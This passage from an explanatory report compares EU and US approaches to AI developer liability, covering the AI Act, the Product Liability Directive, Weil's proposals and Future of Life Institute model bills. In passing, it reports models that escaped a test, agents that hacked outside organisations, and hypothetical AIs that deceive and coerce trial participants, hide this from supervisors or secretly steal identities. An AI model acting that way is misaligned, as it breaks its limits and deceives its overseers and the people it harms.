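The European Union deals with prevention and compensation in separate laws. Its AI Act requires frontier developers to find and reduce the largest dangers in their models, and a regulator can fine those that don't, even if no harm has occurred. Its new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products, including software. The European Commission proposed a third law to help people sue careless AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

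### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It defines this as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering, for example, how it performs on tests and how many businesses use it. This power partly answers Newsom's objection that laws based on size miss small but dangerous models.

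Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents promptly and protect the models from theft and tampering. The article does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the detail is in a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. Under Article 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

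The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into a sequence of steps. The developer first identifies the risks, and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The first three are mainly about misuse.

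Next, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. For each danger, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do. One tier might cover models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer then chooses which tiers are acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model falls within them. If it does not, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The code's examples of safeguards include filtered training data, refusal training, screening and staged access.

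The code lets developers set their own tiers, so it shares some of the weakness of California's SB 53, under which a company can promise less. But developers must justify their tiers to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and send it a report on each model.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for a serious injury.

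OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine only a developer that acted intentionally or negligently.

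The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

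Recent accidents have tested the law more than misuse has. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations over the summer, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report.

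Lawyers disagree about whether the office can restrict a model that is still in testing. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that much of the Act depends on a product reaching the market. The disagreement matters less for misuse, because most people can misuse a model only after its release.

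In 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When software is defective

None of the AI Act's fines go to victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation and applies to products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. It works through national laws, and Germany's version covers apps, other software and AI systems, as Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Products that entered the market earlier remain under laws based on a 1985 directive, which did not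 mention software.

Under the new directive, a maker is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. The claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, so this is a form of strict liability. It is much narrower than full liability for misuse, because a maker whose product was not defective is not liable.

Software is a product under the directive even if the maker supplies it free of charge, so chatbots that people use without paying are products. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business could therefore still be liable.

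Developers may reply that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive's recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret it) say is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the older law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In Megan Garcia's case, Judge Conway similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Dobbs would therefore do best to base a claim on the missing filter rather than on the code.

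A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article refers only to foreseeable "use", but the recitals, which appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

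The final wording is worse for Dobbs than the proposal was, because breaking a stranger's leg is hard to describe as reasonable misuse. But courts must consider all the circumstances, so she can argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse requests for break-in code, especially when its developer knew how easily users could get round the refusal. No court has ruled on that argument, since the new rules are only now taking effect.

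### Proof, damage and third parties

Dobbs would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive gives her more help than ordinary negligence law would. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test reports. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the model was defective.

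The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once Dobbs has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

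Pruitt's crime would not reduce what the developer owes her. Under Article 13, a maker's liability stays the same when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The article does not distinguish between a hacker, who usually turns a product against its owner, and Pruitt, who used one against a stranger.

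Suppose Dobbs's losses are €200,000. In the earlier apportionment example, the developer was 20 percent at fault and paid that share of the damages. Under the directive, it would pay her the full €200,000 and could then try to recover money from Pruitt under national law. If he has only €5,000, the developer bears the other €195,000. John Wentworth's amended rule gives the same result, but he would apply it even if the model had no defect.

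A victim's own fault can reduce the damages, so in a case like Adam Raine's, OpenAI could argue that the user contributed to his own death. But a company's terms of service cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

Only individuals, and people or insurers who take over an individual's claim, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. The directive does not cover property used only for work or, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, money that an AI agent loses for a customer. Dobbs could claim for her leg, but the car park's owner could not claim under the directive for a broken gate.

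A developer has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not if its own testers had found it. Makers are also usually not liable for defects that arise after a sale, unless the defect comes from software they control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that hosts its own model must therefore keep it safe after release. A model does not become defective merely because its maker later releases a better one.

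### One attack under both laws

Suppose Pruitt attacks Dobbs at a car park in Lyon in 2027, using a model released that year. The developer has met Article 55's requirements on weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the other systemic risks, but has left out the filter for break-in code. A weakness that helps people open individual gates probably does not pose a systemic risk, so omitting the filter probably does not breach the AI Act. The developer may still owe Dobbs €200,000 for a defective product.

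Now suppose the developer fitted a good filter, which Pruitt defeated after weeks of effort, but never tested whether its model would help someone with biological weapons. The AI Office could fine it for skipping those tests. Dobbs would probably get no compensation, because the filter gave her the protection she was entitled to expect. She could not use the skipped tests to get a presumption of defect either, because those tests are meant to prevent biological attacks. The table assumes that a court accepts her argument about what the public can expect.

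| What the developer did | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, weapons tests done | No fine | €200,000 to Dobbs |
| Good filter, weapons tests skipped | Possible fine | Nothing |
| No filter, weapons tests skipped | Possible fine | €200,000 to Dobbs |

In either version, the AI Act could also require the developer to report Dobbs's injury if it learned that its model was involved.

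The two laws overlap more when the harm is large. If attackers used a known weakness in the model to cut power to a region's hospitals, the developer might have broken Article 55 by not fixing the weakness. A patient's family could then ask the court to presume a defect, but the court would first have to accept that Article 55 is a product safety rule.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims that the product rules leave out. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of damage that national law recognised. A claimant would still have had to prove fault, meaning a breach of a duty of care under EU or national law.

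The proposal would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault caused an AI's output. A court could have presumed this link if the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage and the breach had probably influenced the output. For AI that was not "high-risk", which would include most chatbots, the presumption would have applied only if the claimant would otherwise find the link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems.

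The proposal would have covered less misuse than its name suggests. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice that a person then chose to act on. A lawsuit like Vandana Joshi's over the Florida State University shooting, which is largely about ChatGPT's answers to the gunman, would probably have fallen outside it. The car park's owner would have had a stronger case, because the chatbot's code moved the gate.

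The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between the EU's governments and Parliament. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Businesses and others with claims outside the product rules must still rely on each country's own law of negligence or contract.

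Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and the Commission defended the withdrawal, as Soares reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026).

### The objection on cost

Technology companies argue that the EU's rules cost too much and leave too much unclear. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, argued against new liability rules in October, saying the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

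The cost of compliance is a bigger problem for small developers. If testing, reports and lawyers cost €30 million a year, that is 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns €300 million. The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations exempts most small companies for now, and the code allows simpler procedures for the rest. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will cross the threshold unless the Commission raises it, as the Act allows.

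Kierans and colleagues reply that good safety records can save developers money. They argue that requiring aviation companies to document their software thoroughly has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence comes from other industries and does not measure what frontier developers would save.

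Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, answered the objection in Parliament by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits Pruitt's case poorly, because a charger that explodes has malfunctioned, while his chatbot did exactly what he asked.

Some of the expense attributed to liability would exist without it. When a defective model injures someone, there are medical bills and lost wages whether or not the developer is liable. Without liability, the victim, an insurer or the public pays them. Liability does add legal fees, and it may lead developers to refuse more harmless requests. But the AI Act cannot replace it, because even a €600 million fine would not pay the victim's medical bills.

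## Proposals for liability without fault

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, Dobbs would have to prove that the developer's model was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who thinks negligence is too narrow for catastrophic risks, would drop both requirements for the most advanced models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills, drafts that any American state could adopt. One follows much of Weil's approach, and the other keeps the defect requirement.

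### The careful driver

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that negligence leaves out some choices that put other people at risk. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others.

Economists distinguish between care, which is how safely people do something, and activity level, which is how much of it they do. Suppose a trip is worth $2 to a driver and carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, a loss of $5 million. The expected harm is $5, so the trip does more harm than good. A careful driver will still go if he is liable only for negligence, but he will stay at home if he has to pay for any death he causes, however careful he was.

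Weil argues that AI developers are in the same position as the careful driver. If OpenAI runs all the standard tests and someone then bypasses the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, OpenAI is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. A court would look for a precaution that OpenAI failed to take, and would probably not ask whether the company should have delayed the model's release until the safeguards improved.

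In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil adds that negligence law only pushes developers to adopt established precautions, while strict liability would also give them a reason to invent new ones. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because developers pay for the harm that actually occurs.

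Weil bases his proposal on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people carry them out carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, sees two obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell, rather than use, dangerous items such as guns. The *Restatement (Third)* also excludes activities in common use, so the doctrine will fit AI less well as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could override both rules.

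Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. He argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks that courts overlook needless car trips because social norms permit ordinary driving, but that no similar norm permits the release of a dangerous model.

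This answers only part of Weil's argument. Hundreds of millions of people benefit from general-purpose models, so courts would rarely find one too harmful for anyone to use. The difficult case is a model that is worth releasing but would do more good if the developer waited six months for better safeguards. A jury could find the early release negligent, but would have little to guide its decision. Under strict liability, the developer would itself have to weigh the delay against the risk of releasing early.

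### Damages for a near miss

Strict liability can't fully deter a developer from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts charge the developer for it through punitive damages, on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

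Equal shares make sense only if all the injuries are equally good signs of the larger danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer can compensate. In the example, the first fraction is 1 percent. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

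Suppose the system's deception injured 50 of the participants (an EP of 1) and an ordinary dosing error injured the other 50 (an EP of 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so participants in the first group receive about $33.3 million each and those in the second about $6.7 million each. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer now has more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

Weil's method also covers misuse. Under it, Dobbs's broken leg counts as a near miss if terrorists could have used the weakness that Pruitt exploited to shut down a power grid.

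Weil concedes that current law is an obstacle to this use of punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award them, and they dislike punitive awards that greatly exceed the compensation. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests putting some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

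The award also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02 percent, each participant would get $2 million instead of $20 million. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. He adds that juries' errors matter little as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

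A more serious problem is that near misses may be too rare. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. If a developer could pay that much after each near miss, a thousand near misses for every catastrophe could make it bear the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, but ten would cover only $100 billion. Terrorists who use a model to make a biological weapon may attack without any near miss beforehand.

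### The strict liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The death and injury thresholds can be met by a single event or by the combined harm from all of a developer's models over 12 months.

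Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the bill gives developers no defence of reasonable care or user misuse. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives help with a bioweapon as an example of what the bill is meant to cover. A developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm was too small, or that its own part was too remote. On the last point, it might argue that a terrorist's crime was a superseding cause, which the bill does not expressly rule out.

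The bill exempts independent users, businesses that build on a model, and universities, although other laws would still apply to them. If one developer builds on another's model, both are liable, and a victim can collect the full damages from either. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm done with modified copies. The developer would rarely escape liability because a user removed the model's safeguards, since such removal is foreseeable with open models.

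For catastrophes, the bill comes very close to full liability for misuse. If terrorists got around excellent safeguards and killed 300 people, the developer would owe damages for every death. The bill does not impose full liability for all misuse, because most misuse causes far less harm.

However, the yearly totals bring in many smaller injuries. Dobbs could not sue under the bill if she were the only person hurt. If the developer's models had caused 499 other substantial injuries in the same 12 months, hers would be the 500th, and all the victims could sue. For a developer with a billion users, 500 injuries is one for every two million users. If each injury cost $200,000, the developer would owe nothing under the bill for 499 injuries and $100 million for 500. It would have a strong reason to dispute every injury when the total was near 500.

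### The product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such thresholds. It classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle a question state courts have left open. Dobbs could sue over her leg injury alone, but she would have to prove a defect.

Under the bill, courts would have to consider how the developer tested the model, whether people could stop it in time, and whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The lack of a filter would greatly help Dobbs's case. If the developer had installed a good filter and Pruitt had spent weeks defeating it, Dobbs would probably lose. The bill therefore falls well short of full liability for misuse.

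Complying with regulations or industry practice would still not by itself defeat a claim, nor would following the state of the art if the developer's safeguards or testing fell short. If someone else had modified the model, the developer would have to prove that the modification changed it in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) would not count as such a change.

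The bill makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable if they helped cause the harm. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, so Pruitt would be one. Dobbs could collect her full $200,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover some of it from Pruitt. The table assumes a jury in a negligence case would put the developer's share at 20 percent, and that the developer's models cause fewer than 500 injuries that year.

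| Case | Negligence | Product liability bill | Strict liability bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, Dobbs hurt | $40,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Good filter, Dobbs hurt | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Good safeguards, terrorists kill 300 | Nothing | Probably nothing | Damages for 300 deaths |

Weil helped design a narrower measure, Rhode Island's S0358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer would be liable because neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it. Dobbs could not rely on this bill because Pruitt intended the attack.

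### Harm that nobody could prevent

A developer could have to pay for harm under strict liability even if it had adopted every known safeguard. Weil responds that the developer could have waited to release the model. If the best available safeguards cannot stop a model from helping to build a bioweapon, the responsible choice may be to delay its release.

The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Ramakrishnan would address this within negligence law by letting the jury infer carelessness without further evidence when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would be less useful in misuse cases like Pruitt's, where the chatbot did what he asked.

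His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm but capture only part of the benefit. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $10 to the average user and earns the developer 10 cents, but carries an expected harm of $1 because a few people use it to hurt themselves or others. Under strict liability the developer would save 90 cents by refusing to answer, although the answer does ten times as much good as harm.

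Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer. A developer with a $1 billion grant would still save 90 cents by refusing the question about medicine. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and no government could set the right payment for everything a chatbot does.

This argument is strong against strict liability for all misuse but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because medical advice rarely kills 100 people at once. But the institute's bill adds up deaths over a year, so a cautious developer might still refuse medical questions.

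### Insurance for the largest risks

Ramakrishnan doubts that insurers could price the risks of a general-purpose model, because people can misuse it in so many ways, but Weil would require developers to have insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would charge a developer for a model's risks as soon as the developer deployed it, and might refuse to cover a reckless developer. A developer that could neither buy cover nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the model. The institute's bills do not require insurance.

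An example from Ramakrishnan's article shows why the amount of cover matters. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of safeguards against a $200 billion disaster. Basic safeguards cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1 percent. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the developer's expected losses, in millions of dollars. The fourth row assumes a $10 billion policy with a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout.

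| Rule | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 60 | 75 | 205 |
| Negligence, court requires advanced | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| Negligence, court requires comprehensive | 60 | 75 | 200 |
| Strict liability with insurance | 160 | 125 | 215 |
| Cost to society | 2,010 | 1,050 | 400 |

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives a developer near bankruptcy better incentives than strict liability does. That is true if courts require only the advanced safeguards. But courts applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive ones, which cost $150 million more and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. The developer's cheapest option would then be to fit the basic safeguards and risk bankruptcy.

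With insurance, the advanced safeguards are the developer's cheapest choice under strict liability. The developer would choose the comprehensive safeguards only if its assets and insurance together exceeded $37.5 billion, far more than a $10 billion policy would provide.

### Small developers and open release

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that strict liability gives companies no list of requirements to follow, so they would not face different requirements in different states. The institute's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would also spare most small developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would face the same damages as Google with much less money to pay them, but its victims would be hurt just as badly.

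Open-weight developers would face more risk, because they would be liable for five years for copies they could not monitor or recall. Ramakrishnan expects many models to have powerful hacking abilities soon. Publishing another such model might then help defenders more than attackers, but a strict rule could still discourage its release.

But he points out that strict liability could encourage open release. A developer that hosts its own model has records that may show whether the model helped with an attack. If the attacker downloaded an open model, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Negligence law has the same problem, but there the developer also risks a jury finding the open release careless.

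### Liability and the search for risks

Ramakrishnan's most important objection, which applies to negligence as well as strict liability, is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models and from investigating or disclosing the ones they find. Finding a danger creates evidence that the model can cause harm and that the developer knew about it, which helps victims prove causation and may expose the developer to punitive damages. Careful testing can also help a developer show reasonable care, but a self-interested company may decide that the risk outweighs this benefit.

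Makers of toxic chemicals have similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test their products and disclose the results. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially worrying in AI because regulation is weak and the developers have most of the expertise. Society relies on them to discover how their models might help with biological weapons or escape human control.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this problem worse, even though the victim would no longer have to prove what the developer knew. Evidence of wrongdoing would still increase the damages, and evidence of causation would become more costly to the developer.

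Suppose a careful developer faces a 10 percent chance of a $100 million harm. Without detailed records, victims can prove the model's involvement 30 percent of the time, and with them, 80 percent. Under strict liability, the developer can expect to pay $3 million without the records and $8 million with them, so keeping them adds $5 million to its expected liability. Under negligence, it owes nothing in either case if the court recognises that it took care, and the records may help show that it did.

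Weil's punitive damages could add to the problem, because a developer's estimate of the catastrophic risk would be useful evidence for a jury setting the award. He would base the award on what the developer knew or should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But a jury would struggle to guess the result of a test that nobody ran. The institute's product liability bill partly addresses this. It directs courts to consider the quality of a developer's testing, requires developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and lets courts draw adverse conclusions from missing records. The strict liability bill has no such provisions.

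Ramakrishnan also warns that, after a disaster, a developer awaiting a judgment that could bankrupt it may have little to lose by taking more risks. For example, it might rush to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

He suggests several changes for legislatures to consider. Developers could owe extra damages if they failed to look for and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. A developer could also face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival used.

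Ramakrishnan doubts these measures would be enough, because any form of liability makes it expensive for a company to discover bad news. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024, he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

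Weil responds to proposals for regulation by arguing that officials know too little to write rules that would make frontier models safe. This objection is weaker against a duty to test and report, because officials can require a developer to look for a danger before anyone knows how to remove it.

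## Proposals to shield developers

While Weil and the Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for misuse more often, other proposals would make them pay less often or not at all. The closest American precedent is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes other people commit with their products.

### Immunity for gun makers

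Congress passed the Act in response to many suits that cities and shooting victims had brought against the gun industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). In 1998 Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and four distributors, alleging that the industry created a public nuisance and imposed extra costs on the city's police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans made a claim more like Dobbs's, that manufacturers had failed to use technology that would stop anyone but a gun's registered owner from firing it.

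Senator Larry Craig, who sponsored the Act, called the suits abusive. Senator Dianne Feinstein answered that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even if somebody else is liable too, and that no other industry had such immunity. Opponents also pointed out that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry.

Under the Act, which is now part of the U.S. Code, nobody may sue a gun maker or seller over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. There are six exceptions:

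- Victims can sue a person convicted of supplying a gun for use in certain serious crimes.
- They can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it (negligent entrustment), or whose negligence consisted of breaking a safety law.
- They can sue a maker or seller that knowingly violated a statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a legal cause of the harm.
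- Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- Victims can sue over a defect in a gun's design or manufacture.
- The US attorney general can enforce federal gun laws.

The exception for defects is much narrower than it looks, because the Act treats a crime committed by deliberately firing the gun as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would decide whether the crime was a superseding cause. If a similar Act covered AI, Pruitt's crime would defeat Dobbs's claim however cheap the filter was.

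An earlier version of the bill would have let victims sue when a company's recklessness or gross negligence (extreme carelessness) caused a death or injury. Congress left that exception out of the final Act.

Most disputes have concerned the exception for knowing violations. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used it to sue over the marketing of the rifle used in the shooting. They relied on Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices, which is not specifically about guns, and settled for $73 million in 2022.

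In 2021 Mexico's government sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over the costs of gun violence in Mexico, arguing that the companies had helped dealers break federal gun laws. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025).

Mexico alleged that the makers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control those dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that helping with a crime requires active participation. Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that the makers assisted, and the makers sold to rogue dealers on the same terms as to honest ones. Their failure to stop the rogue dealers showed indifference at most. Many law-abiding people also bought the guns that supposedly appealed to cartels. The Court added that Mexico's reading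 of the exception "would swallow most of the rule".

This reasoning resembles that in *Twitter v. Taamneh* and would be a problem for Dobbs if AI developers had the same immunity. The developer offered its chatbot to Pruitt on the same terms as to everyone else, and leaving out a filter is not active participation in a crime.

### New York's "reasonable controls"

In 2021 New York passed a gun industry law that legislators designed to fit the exception for knowing violations. The law imposes something very close to a duty of care, because it requires companies that sell guns in the state to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent people from unlawfully possessing, using or selling them. Examples include screening buyers, protecting stock from theft and guarding against sales to people who are buying for someone else, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert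 Denial in NSSF v. James* (2026).

Gun companies challenged the 2021 law, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). In 2008 the same court had blocked a case brought by New York City because the suit relied on a general nuisance law that courts had never applied to such conduct by gun suppliers. The 2021 law regulates the gun industry directly, so it falls within the exception. Because the companies sued before the state had enforced the law against them, they had to show that it was invalid in every possible application. A company that the state later sues can still argue that the federal Act protects it in that case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

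The National Shooting Sports Foundation (2026), the gun industry's trade association, told the Supreme Court that a state could now evade the federal Act just by writing a general tort duty into a statute about guns. That is largely true, but the exception still requires a knowing violation, so a seller that carelessly overlooks a gap in its controls should remain protected.

If Congress gave AI developers the gun law's immunity with the same exceptions, a state could respond with a law requiring reasonable controls on misuse. Dobbs would have a good case under that state law, because the developer knew about the weakness and had the filter ready. If a developer had never tested its model, someone hurt by it would find a knowing violation harder to prove. Congress could also narrow the exceptions. A discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office (2026) would amend the ones in the gun law.

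### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would shield frontier developers only from claims over the largest harms. These are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. They include such harms caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make or use.

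The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill that would shield a developer from liability if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

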